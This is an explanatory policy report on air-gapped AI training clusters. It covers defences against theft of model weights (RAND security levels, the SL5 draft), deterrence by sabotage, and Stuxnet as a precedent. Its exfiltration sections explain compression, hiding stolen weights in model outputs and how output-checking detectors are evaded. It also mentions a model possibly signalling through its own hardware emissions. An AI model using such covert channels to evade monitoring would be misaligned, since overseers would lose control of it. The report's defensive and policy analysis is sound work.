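# Air-gapped AI training clusters: protection against theft and protection against cyber sabotage

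## Training clusters, air gaps and deterrence by sabotage

An air-gapped AI training cluster is a large set of linked AI chips, with its own storage and internal networks, that has no network connection to the outside world. Data enters or leaves only on physical media that people carry. This isolation makes the trained model hard to steal. It also makes the project hard to disrupt remotely, which matters if rival states are to deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to disrupt one another's projects.

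Suppose intelligence analysts in one country learn that a rival has disconnected its largest training cluster from every outside network. The rival may fear theft, as any owner of an expensive and easily copied asset would. Or it may be preparing a breakout, a rapid push to decisive AI capability before others can react, and want to prevent anyone from interrupting. The analysts can't tell which from the disconnection alone. If the rival fears theft, their government can leave the cluster alone and might well copy the precaution. If the rival is preparing a breakout, their government would want to act soon, but it has just lost its least violent means of doing so, cyber sabotage.

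Developers may also want to isolate a training cluster to contain the model itself. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the decision followed a series of incidents. According to *Rogue AI threat* (IANS, 2026), the company's stated reasons include the current limits of alignment research and monitoring. The announcement does not establish an air gap, because a model without internet access can still be in a cluster that has outside connections for other purposes.

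### Theft and sabotage

Training a model means adjusting the numbers that make it up, called weights. The cluster runs the model on enormous amounts of data, measures the errors in its outputs, and computes a small correction to each weight, called a gradient. It repeats this cycle until the errors shrink. Anyone who copies the final weights has a copy of the model.

A stolen copy of a model's weights is valuable because running a model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief also needs the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND considered it harder to keep secret than the weights and thought it might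 be possible to infer from them. At least one model among the most capable of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

Exfiltration is copying data out of a protected network without permission. Cyber sabotage is using software or network access to corrupt, slow or halt a project. Security engineers class theft as a breach of confidentiality, and sabotage as a breach of integrity (somebody has altered the data, code or weights) or availability (the machines stop). Stealing frontier weights over the network requires moving terabytes of data out. A saboteur has to get something in, but it can be as small as some corrupted files or a command to a cooling system.

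### Degrees of isolation

Networks differ in how far they are open to the outside, and four positions on the scale are enough here:

- A connected network exchanges data with the outside in both directions, with firewalls and monitoring software deciding what may pass.
- An outbound-limited network keeps its connection but has a cap, best enforced in hardware, on how much data can leave per unit of time.
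- A one-way network has a data diode at its boundary, a device that lets data pass in one direction only. Pointed inward, the diode admits training data and releases nothing. Pointed outward, it releases results and admits nothing.
- An air-gapped network has no connection at all.

These labels describe a boundary, and one installation can have several boundaries. The clearest example is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from the leading AI laboratories. It specifies a network with no external connections, which may join several sites through encrypted links. The network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and the systems that use them directly. A hardware cap limits what can leave each enclave for the wider network. A cluster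 described as "air-gapped" may therefore span several sites, and its weights may or may not be isolated further within it.

### RAND's five security levels

Isolation makes a developer's work slower and less convenient, so how much of it makes sense depends on who is likely to attack. RAND sorted attackers into classes by their resources and defined five security levels based on the strongest class a system should withstand. It also listed benchmark security measures for each level. The table shows the attackers and only the measures that relate to isolation, which are a small part of the full benchmarks.

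| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Measures bearing on isolation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and people who attack at random | Sensitive data stays inside the organisation |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders | Central storage; access through software interfaces that resist copying |
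| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Isolated weight storage with hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

RAND is less confident about its highest security level, SL5. A system at SL4 or below can "likely" thwart its attackers, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It also exempted models in production use from complete isolation, since a service for customers has to answer requests from outside. A training cluster doesn't have to, so it is easier to isolate.

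The levels have become common vocabulary. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled talks on an SL3 standard and the SL5 draft for a workshop on AI data centre security.

RAND considered only theft, copying and mimicry of model weights, not integrity or availability. Its list of 38 attack methods includes digital access to air-gapped networks but omits the poisoning of training data because that seldom helps a thief. Thiergart and colleagues kept the name of RAND's top security level, SL5, but extended its purpose to cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. They assume a state adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend, and they note that such a state may want either to acquire a rival's AI capabilities or to prevent the rival from having them. Two systems labelled SL5 may therefore have been designed to resist different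 adversaries.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence traditionally means persuading somebody that the costs and risks of an act outweigh its benefits (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023, *Beyond deterrence*). In 1960, Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of doing this (Rushby, 2025, *An introduction to deterrence by denial*). Deterrence by punishment threatens costs beyond the failure of the act, while deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, so that there is little to gain from trying.

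*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States promise economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences for stealing weights, which is deterrence by punishment. A laboratory that keeps its weights behind an air gap relies instead on deterrence by denial, which does not require identifying the thief.

Several of the theorists in Rushby's survey regard denial as more reliable than punishment. Lawrence Freedman argues that a state that carries out a denial threat gains control of the situation, whereas one that punishes is still trying to coerce an opponent who retains the choice. Paul Davis adds that the adversary must *see* a credible capability to stop him. Navies demonstrate theirs through exercises. This is harder in cyber operations, because an attacker who demonstrates a way into a network gives the owner reason to close it.

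Denial can work through attack as well as defence. A state that could reliably wreck a rival's training run would deny the rival the gains of a breakout. In the opening case, then, both governments may be practising denial, one against thieves and the other against a breakout. The air gap that helps the first government prevent theft also makes it harder for the second to sabotage the training run.

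### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence by sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025.

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state about to build it threatens its rivals' survival whether or not it can control the system. If it keeps control, it may develop weapons that undo nuclear deterrence and leave every rival at its mercy. If it loses control, the system itself endangers them. Rivals will therefore disable the project first, and a state that expects this has little reason to attempt it. Hendrycks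 and colleagues present this as a description of where the great powers already stand as much as a recommendation, because they consider AI projects fairly easy to sabotage.

MAIM is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics who doubt that the threat would deter, points out that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged the project. In Snyder's terms, MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial.

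The authors arrange the means of interference on an escalation ladder, and want rival states to agree on its rungs so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war:

1. Espionage: reading the messages of AI developers, and spying on their devices and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage: quietly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often, or using insiders to tamper with data or weights.
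3. Overt cyberattack: visibly disrupting a data centre or its power plant, or deleting code.
4. Physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that feed them.
5. Broader hostilities: attacks on many data centres, or threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Threats against unrelated assets, on the fifth rung, are punishment in the ordinary sense. Surprisingly, Hendrycks and colleagues place stealing model weights on the second rung, alongside degrading training runs, probably because a stolen copy removes the lead that made the project threatening. A network that prevents theft therefore removes one option for a rival who follows MAIM, even if every form of disruption remains possible.

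Hendrycks and colleagues want states to rely mainly on the second and third rungs. They advise expanding the stock of cyberattacks against AI projects to avoid physical strikes, which they think are probably unnecessary. The attacks they list include poisoning training data, corrupting weights and gradients, interfering with the software that handles faulty chips, and undermining cooling or power. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a disappointing result would not necessarily indicate sabotage. Some of these attacks would leave few traces and cause little diplomatic damage. A missile strike would be obvious and diplomatically damaging, but they hold that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic weapons. Burying the cluster would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, raise the total cost to several hundred billion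 dollars, and still leave it exposed to hackers and insiders.

Deterrence by sabotage requires that AI projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their own defences to preserve deterrence, and they favour formal understandings against fortifying large data centres. They warn that even rumours of such hardening could cause alarm. Yet in the same strategy they ask states to secure model weights against terrorists and other rogue actors. The two requests are compatible while the thieves are much less capable than the saboteurs. A system at RAND's SL3 should stop a terrorist group but may well remain vulnerable to a great power. A developer who fears theft by a great power, however, needs SL4 or SL5, and that level of security also keeps out the saboteurs on whom MAIM relies.

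### Telling the two protections apart

Timing makes the difficulty worse. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard primarily for a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research, the stage at which a model is most worth stealing. Hendrycks and Khoja single out fully autonomous AI research as the activity that would clearly warrant disruption. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to switch on all the protections within six months of deciding to, so an observer might lose sight of a cluster fairly suddenly, at about the time its rivals are most nervous. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardened its project while refusing transparency and negotiation, they would take this as confirmation of belligerent intentions.

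An air gap alone does not show whether a cluster was designed to prevent only theft or sabotage as well. RAND considered only theft and arrived at a completely isolated network, and Thiergart and colleagues also arrived at an air gap when they considered both threats. The designs may differ in their details. The SL5 draft already varies its building requirements according to whether the main concern is theft of weights and keys or extends to sabotage, which suggests that a facility's purpose could be partly reflected in its construction.

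The question is therefore whether protection against theft can be separated from protection against sabotage. A network might be designed to stop weights from leaving while still leaving a rival some means of halting the project. Alternatively, the rival might be able to obtain evidence showing which kind of protection is in place.

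## How network isolation stops the theft of model weights

To steal a model over a network, an intruder first has to get into the developer's systems, perhaps with a stolen password or through outdated software. The intruder then moves between machines, gaining access rights along the way, until reaching one that holds the weights. Next, the intruder has to copy the weights to a computer outside. This is easy with most stolen data, since customer records or emails are small enough to send in minutes. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that this volume makes theft harder.

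An air gap makes it harder to break into the cluster and to get the model weights out. A limit on outbound data is a precaution in case an intruder is already inside, and it only slows the copying.

### How long the transfer takes

The time a theft takes depends on the size of the file and the rate at which the intruder can send it:

time = file size / usable outbound rate

An intruder can usually use only part of the connection's capacity, because legitimate traffic needs some of it and a sudden surge would attract attention. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes about 4.4 hours, so an intruder could finish overnight. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 185 days.

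Whether half a year is long enough depends on whether the security team finds the leak or the model loses its value in that time. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, observe that a very fast leak is over before anyone can respond, while one that lasts days or weeks gives the security team a chance to find it. After months or years, the stolen model may no longer be worth having.

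Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detecting the intruder on any given day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With their value for *p*, 0.1%, a 185-day theft would succeed about 83% of the time, compared with about 16% if *p* were 1%. A slow connection is a weak defence against a patient thief unless somebody is looking for intruders or the model goes out of date fairly quickly.

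Most other defences against exfiltration work only if they detect it. Monitoring software looks for unusual traffic, and inspection tools check that outgoing data has the expected format. These fail if the stolen data looks ordinary, or if the intruder has taken over the machine that does the checking. A hardware cap limits how many bits can leave per second, whoever sends them and whatever they contain, and an intruder who controls the software behind it still can't send any faster. Thiergart and colleagues use the cap in the SL5 standard because it limits theft even when nobody notices it.

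The cap on outgoing data works only if every route out of the network passes through it and the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately leaves. If a cluster needs to send out a terabyte of results every day, a limit high enough to allow this will also let the weights out within days. Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer in this position needs other controls.

### Compression, cover traffic and parallel leaks

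A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work well immediately. A thief can accept more damage to the model and repair it later with further training, at a small fraction of the original cost. Brown and colleagues tested this by dividing the weights into small groups and replacing each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way and retrained the damaged model.

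They report that attackers could shrink a model 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss. The effect on a 2-terabyte file would be as follows.

| Usable outbound rate | Uncompressed | 16-fold compression | 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days | 2 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 51 years | 3 years | 185 days |

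The evidence for these ratios comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and after retraining it scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, against 56.5% for the original. Compressing a 7-billion-weight model about tenfold cut its score from 70.5% to 48.5%, though they retrained this one on much less data. The evidence for the higher ratios is a 70-billion-weight model. They could reconstruct its weights with little numerical error from a tenth of a bit each, but did not fully evaluate how well the model then worked. Still, a developer who sets a cap using the uncompressed size is probably overestimating the delay by at least a factor of ten. Special training to make the weights harder to compress helps only slightly, as it made compression just 3–10% harder.

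An intruder who controls the server can hide stolen data in ordinary model outputs. A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and selects each one partly at random from several plausible candidates. The intruder can instead select candidates that encode the stolen data, and the answer will still read normally. Hiding data inside innocent-looking data in this way is called steganography.

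The speed of such a leak depends on what the service produces. Brown and colleagues consider a public service running a model with 1.8 trillion weights, where the thief controls 200,000 user accounts and can use a tenth of the data each one receives. If every account gets ten pages of text a day, the uncompressed weights take roughly 6,000 days to leak. Adding one image per account per day cuts this to 118 days. If the accounts also receive half an hour each of voice and video, the leak takes under four hours. A training cluster doesn't need to send videos to customers, so its owner can set a much lower cap on outgoing data.

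The developer can also check the outputs. If the server records the random seed behind each answer, a trusted machine can rerun the prompt with that seed and should get the same tokens. Small numerical differences between machines cause some mismatches even when nothing is being stolen, and a careful thief can disguise stolen data as these mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that such checks could slow a theft at least a hundredfold. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) later tested the earlier detector in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. When set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, the detector missed one kind of attack entirely and raised false alarms on nearly every stream of answers that contained no stolen data.

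Their own detector accumulates weak evidence over many answers. It caught the attack that the earlier detector had missed, usually within 15 responses, and raised no false alarms in the same tests. But it missed some attacks by an intruder who knew the random seeds and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can narrow this channel but not close it, since the server still has to send out answers. Narrowing it may be enough to stop the bulk theft of weights, but it won't stop the theft of something as small as a password or an encryption key.

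A thief can also leak the weights from many places at once, and the rates add up. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, together they could send 10 gigabits per second, enough to leak our 2-terabyte file in 27 minutes. The cap therefore has to be placed where all the outgoing traffic comes together. Extra copies of the model raise the same problem, because a thief who reached ten copies behind separate caps of 1 megabit per second could leak the weights in under three weeks.

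### The SL5 network

The SL5 draft places a limit on outbound data inside an air gap. A remote thief would have to get the weights out of the enclave that holds them, despite the limit, and then get them across the air gap.

Training, running the model, fine-tuning it, and studying its internal workings take place inside the weight enclaves, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Each enclave must stay within a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If staff need to move more data than the cap allows, they must carry it on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the size of the cap, which would depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. They also leave open whether an enclave needs its own building, room, or only racks.

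Because the cap has to be low, the draft includes ways to send less data out of the enclave. Systems that exchange large amounts of data with the model can go inside the enclave. The enclave can remove the model's intermediate reasoning and release only its answers, or combine many results into a summary. A powerful model might send out only the plan for an experiment, and weaker models in the wider network would write the code.

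The draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, at each end of a link between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this is enough to secure a long-distance connection against a capable state.

If the encryption on a link failed, an eavesdropper could read the code, experimental results and model outputs that crossed it. The weights would be safer, because the cap protects them and large transfers between enclaves don't use the link. But an attacker who could also insert traffic would have a way into a network that was supposed to have no outside connection.

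Data can also leave without any connection. Computers emit faint radio signals and draw varying amounts of power, and a well-equipped spy can extract information from both. The draft calls for radio shielding around the secure areas and filters on their power supply. It bans wireless equipment and, where safety codes permit, windows. Racks that process the protected models need a further enclosure that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues want this second layer partly because an advanced AI model might be able to communicate by manipulating its own hardware's emissions.

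### RAND's secure inference centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, describes a facility that only runs finished models (called inference) and is meant to protect them at SL5. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes. Engineers would formally verify the protocols between the parts, which means proving mathematically that they behave as specified, because testing can only cover the cases somebody thought to try.

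An inference centre that uses a diode still needs an outbound limit. The centre has to release answers, and a diode that points outward could carry stolen weights as easily as answers if nothing restricted the volume or the format. The diode does stop anyone from using the outgoing path to send commands in.

The two designs were also developed differently. Thiergart and colleagues added stricter requirements to the standard US government catalogue of security controls, while trying to keep AI research possible. In a similar design exercise for an AI data centre, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) listed the steps that the centre had to perform and then cut every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, very few people on site, and a service that users could expect to be slow and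 intermittent. In their view, adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

RAND says that developers could build secure inference centres today with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response, but says that fixed software and limited connectivity make them unsuitable for most other uses. They would be especially unsuitable for training, because researchers constantly change their code. A developer could keep a finished model in such a centre, but the cluster that trained it would still need something closer to the SL5 network.

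### What isolation leaves exposed

These measures work because weights are large, but much of what a rival would like to know about an AI project is small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report from July, examines the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. A page describing a new training method takes up about 3 kilobytes and would pass through a 1-megabit cap in a fortieth of a second. A researcher could also remember the method and pass it on. According to participants in RAND's workshop, the attention mechanism behind today's language models is compact enough that somebody could have leaked it in a casual conversation at a party.

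Unlike stolen weights, a stolen algorithmic insight is useless until the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can then improve every later model. RAND cites estimates that better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. For a state that already has large clusters, a few good insights might be worth more than a copy of one model.

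Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 methods of attack and asked 20 experts about them. The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning employees who talk too freely, take bribes, give in to extortion or join the company as spies. The main defence in the RAND framework is to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people know all of it. At the highest level, nobody is allowed to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may face travel restrictions and have to live on site. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a developer could spend heavily on an air gap and still lose much of its technical lead through its staff.

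Insiders can also take the weights. A portable drive can hold 2 terabytes, so limiting the network's outbound rate does not stop someone who can carry one out. Brown and colleagues exclude this case from their calculations. The SL5 draft allows only people with the highest internal clearance to enter the secure areas unescorted. It also requires at least two of them to be present at all times and two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. These two-person rules only help if the second person is honest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough against a hostile state, and think governments may have to help.

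Hardware may be compromised before it arrives. An attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses the chip's other security features. In an isolated cluster, the attacker would still need a way to get the data out, and the cap and shielding would limit the backdoor unless they had been compromised too. This makes the boundary devices particularly attractive targets and is a good reason to buy the encryption devices from different suppliers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the purchase of components from China. Tampered hardware can also be used for sabotage, which may not require sending anything out.

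### What isolation costs

Isolation would affect researchers' daily work. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding in a weight enclave, so researchers couldn't type a command there and see the result. All code would have to be tested and signed first. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the disruption by allowing faster experiments in confined environments elsewhere in the network, but staff there would still work in secure rooms without phones or video calls.

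Isolation could hinder training more. Developers who train a model across several sites need to exchange gradients, the corrections to its weights, usually every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues warn that their rules may make such training infeasible. They mention a speculative alternative in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media. A daily delivery of 2 terabytes is equivalent to a constant 185 megabits per second, so drives could carry a useful amount of data. But each site would train for a day without the others' updates, and developers would need training methods that tolerate this delay. They could instead put the whole cluster in one place, if it had enough land and electricity.

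Developers also have to commit early, because they can't easily add shielding to a finished building and chip makers need years to design new security features. Current commercial AI chips don't meet the SL5 requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial security designs generally don't cover physical attacks on the chip.

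Experts disagree about how much of this protection is worthwhile. In the RAND study of algorithmic insights, some experts with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned the need for shielded and soundproofed facilities, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. The two groups largely agreed about the need for security and how much it burdens researchers, but disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justified that burden.

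### Current practice

The leading laboratories are preparing for this level of security, but much of the work is still at the design stage. The SL5 Task Force aims to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. It thanks the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, for their contributions, but notes that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both studies on detecting stolen weights in model outputs. Anthropic and the security company Irregular have also published a design paper on confidential inference, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs. For the lower levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend measures that are largely standard industry practice, and they think most frontier developers may already follow them.

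Government guidance is at an early stage too. In July 2026 NIST released a draft of Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), for comment until late September. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management. The access zone connects users to outside networks, and the storage zone may exchange data and models with other organisations, so the draft describes a connected data centre rather than an isolated one.

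Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave the building, the supply chain, the staff, and the control systems for power and cooling to a related project. A developer building an air-gapped cluster would need guidance on all of these, since an intruder who can't use the network will have to try one of them instead.

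## How cyber sabotage reaches a cluster and what isolation takes away

A saboteur can succeed by getting something harmful into a training cluster, or by causing something the cluster depends on to fail, without taking anything out. An air gap stops a saboteur from interfering with the computers remotely, but the cluster still needs training data, code, spare parts, electricity and cooling, and people go in and out of it every day.

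### Routes into the cluster

| What the saboteur interferes with | Result for the project | Is a live network connection necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or code | A model that is weaker than it should be or has a hidden flaw | No, because staff bring both in even across an air gap |
| Software that runs the cluster | Training stops, or slows as working chips drop out | Usually, unless the harmful code arrives with an update |
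| Cooling and power controls | Machines shut down or wear out early | For remote interference, yes, but perhaps only to the building's own systems |
| Chips and other hardware | Early failures, wrong results or a hidden way in | No, because the tampering happens before delivery |
| Staff and contractors | Any of the above | No |

Training data is hard to keep clean because developers need so much of it from outside. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in an isolated staging area until automated tools and human reviewers have checked it. They concede that the best available tools are not good enough against a sophisticated adversary, and they list reliable detection as an open research question. Their SL5 draft therefore limits what leaves a weight enclave more dependably than it checks the data that enters. They also worry that an adversary could tamper with data and software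 together to increase the damage. Code is easier to control because only tested and signed code may run in the enclave, although testers can miss a carefully hidden flaw.

The computers and the building often have separate control systems, and an air gap around one doesn't isolate the other. If a supplier maintains the cooling plant over the internet, a saboteur may be able to stop the cluster without reaching any of its computers. The cluster also usually depends on electricity from outside the site. In April 2021 an explosion and blackout hit Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021) raised the possibility that the loss of power alone had wrecked the plant's fast-spinning centrifuges. AI chips have no spinning parts, so a power cut would normally interrupt a training run without destroying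 the machines.

An attacker can tamper with hardware before it is installed, and IAPS includes cables, cooling equipment and power systems in this risk as well as chips. Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample of the AI chips in each delivery and periodically inspecting critical components, for example with X-rays. Sampling works well for finding widespread faults but poorly for rare ones. If an attacker tampered with 10 of 100,000 chips and the developer tested 1,000 at random, the chance of testing at least one of the ten would be about 10%. But ten bad chips might do little harm, because developers of large clusters expect some chips to fail.

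An air gap gives the least protection against insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a rival could use planted or extorted employees in chip factories as well as in the AI project. They also point out that a rival could sabotage an underground data centre during its long construction. The same applies to an air-gapped cluster, because for much of its construction the isolated network does not exist yet and many outside contractors have access to the site.

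### Why a limit on outgoing data barely affects sabotage

A thief has to move a very large file, but a saboteur may need only a small one. If a link were limited to 1 megabit per second in each direction, stealing 2 terabytes of weights would take about 185 days, while delivering a harmful file of 1 megabyte would take eight seconds. Even if the thief compressed the weights a hundredfold, stealing them would take 20,000 times as long as delivering the harmful file.

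The cap in the SL5 draft applies only to outgoing data, so it wouldn't delay the harmful file. A developer could also limit incoming data, but a cap that held up 1 megabyte for 185 days would have to be about half a bit per second. At that rate, 20 terabytes of training data would take about ten million years to deliver. Any usable limit on incoming data would therefore barely delay the saboteur's megabyte, which would make up one part in 20 million of that training data.

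A data diode that only lets data in doesn't help either, because a harmful file can enter along with the training data. One that only lets data out keeps the file out, but then staff have to bring in the training data some other way.

The file may be small, but preparing it can take a lot of work. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) estimates that well over half of its development cost went into hiding the attack. He also concludes that its developers must have tested it on a working copy of part of the plant, with real uranium gas in the centrifuges. An attacker could build a test copy of an AI cluster more easily, since many AI developers use the same commercial chips and much of the same software. Langner makes a similar point about power stations, which use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers.

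The saboteur would still need to know how the target cluster is set up, and somebody has to get that information across the air gap. Protection against theft therefore also helps against sabotage, but only a little, because an employee could remember the most useful parts.

### How Stuxnet crossed the air gap

The United States and Israel were the main developers of Stuxnet, according to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), which reviews the scholarly debate about it. They wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme without bombing it. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' gas pressure or speed so that they would wear out or break, while the operators saw normal readings.

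Langner distinguishes two versions of Stuxnet. The earlier one dates from 2007 or before, and somebody had to install it directly on a computer used to program equipment at the Natanz enrichment plant, or pass on an infected file. The later version could spread by itself through local networks and on USB drives. Langner infers that the attackers had lost their direct access by then, or had never had access to the people who set up the part of the plant they now wanted to damage. They instead infected the computers of contractors, who had weaker security than the plant and legitimate reasons to connect their laptops to its machines.

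Who delivered the earlier version is disputed. In 2019, the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the Netherlands had played a key role, and the suspected courier was then an Iranian engineer. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that the newspaper, after a two-year investigation, named a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben. He allegedly brought the malware in on a water pump, but the exact method is still unclear, according to the security news site OODA Loop. These reports are compatible with Langner's analysis if a recruited engineer delivered the early version and contractors unknowingly carried in the later one.

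In all these accounts, the attackers relied on people who already had permission to enter. Langner considers air gaps useful but insufficient, and is scathing about experts who recommended them as the answer to Stuxnet. The SL5 draft has stricter rules than Natanz seems to have had, since a contractor couldn't run unsigned code in a weight enclave. But it also requires people to carry physical media for any large transfer out of an enclave.

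### How much damage Stuxnet did

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It is based on *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which used quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to show that Iran removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. This was a little over 11% of the peak of 8,692 installed, or nearly a fifth of those in operation.

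Iran's centrifuges broke often even without interference. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that as many as 10% could fail in a year, or roughly 870 at the peak number of centrifuges. So Stuxnet may have broken slightly more centrifuges in a few months than would otherwise break in a bad year. Albright and colleagues considered whether a batch of badly made parts caused the breakages, but thought this didn't explain the timing. They couldn't confirm that the plant used the equipment Stuxnet was written to attack.

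Estimates of the delay vary even more. The US government put it at a year and a half to two years, and Langner at about two years. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the attack at best slowed the rate of enrichment for a while. Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), finds the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggests that the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance.

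The production figures support the sceptics' view, although they don't rule out a delay. According to an analysis by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Output rose even while Iran was replacing the broken centrifuges. But Albright and colleagues point out that the machines were producing far less than their design allowed, so Iran may have wanted a larger increase than it got. These figures don't support DutchNews's report that Stuxnet halted the nuclear programme.

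Langner thinks the attackers never intended to destroy the plant. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so he estimates that even wrecking every running machine wouldn't have set Iran back more than two years. Occasional unexplained failures could cause a similar delay and also make Iranian engineers doubt their own competence. Aanonsen, drawing on the journalist David Sanger's reporting, writes that managers at Natanz blamed human error.

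Lindsay argues that cyberattacks give strong states slightly more power over weak ones, and that defence is more feasible than people tend to assume because such weapons are hard to build. This offers little encouragement to a state that hopes to sabotage a rival's AI project. The United States and Israel had years to prepare Stuxnet, and their target was a much weaker state using an unreliable, outdated centrifuge design. In MAIM the opponents would be the leading AI powers, and the attacker might have only months. Stuxnet also did not put Natanz permanently out of action. Aanonsen notes that Israel and the United States attacked the site by conventional means in June 2025.

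### What a saboteur loses at an air gap

An intruder in a connected network can come back repeatedly, watch the effects of each change, wait for a useful moment, and try something else if the first attempt fails. An air gap removes most of these abilities even if a harmful file reaches the cluster.

Being unable to retry can greatly reduce a saboteur's chance of success. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, ten independent attempts have about an 89% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a failure can alert the defenders or reveal that the whole approach is wrong, so the advantage of ten attempts would be smaller. But a saboteur who has to find a new courier or contractor each time may get only one or two attempts.

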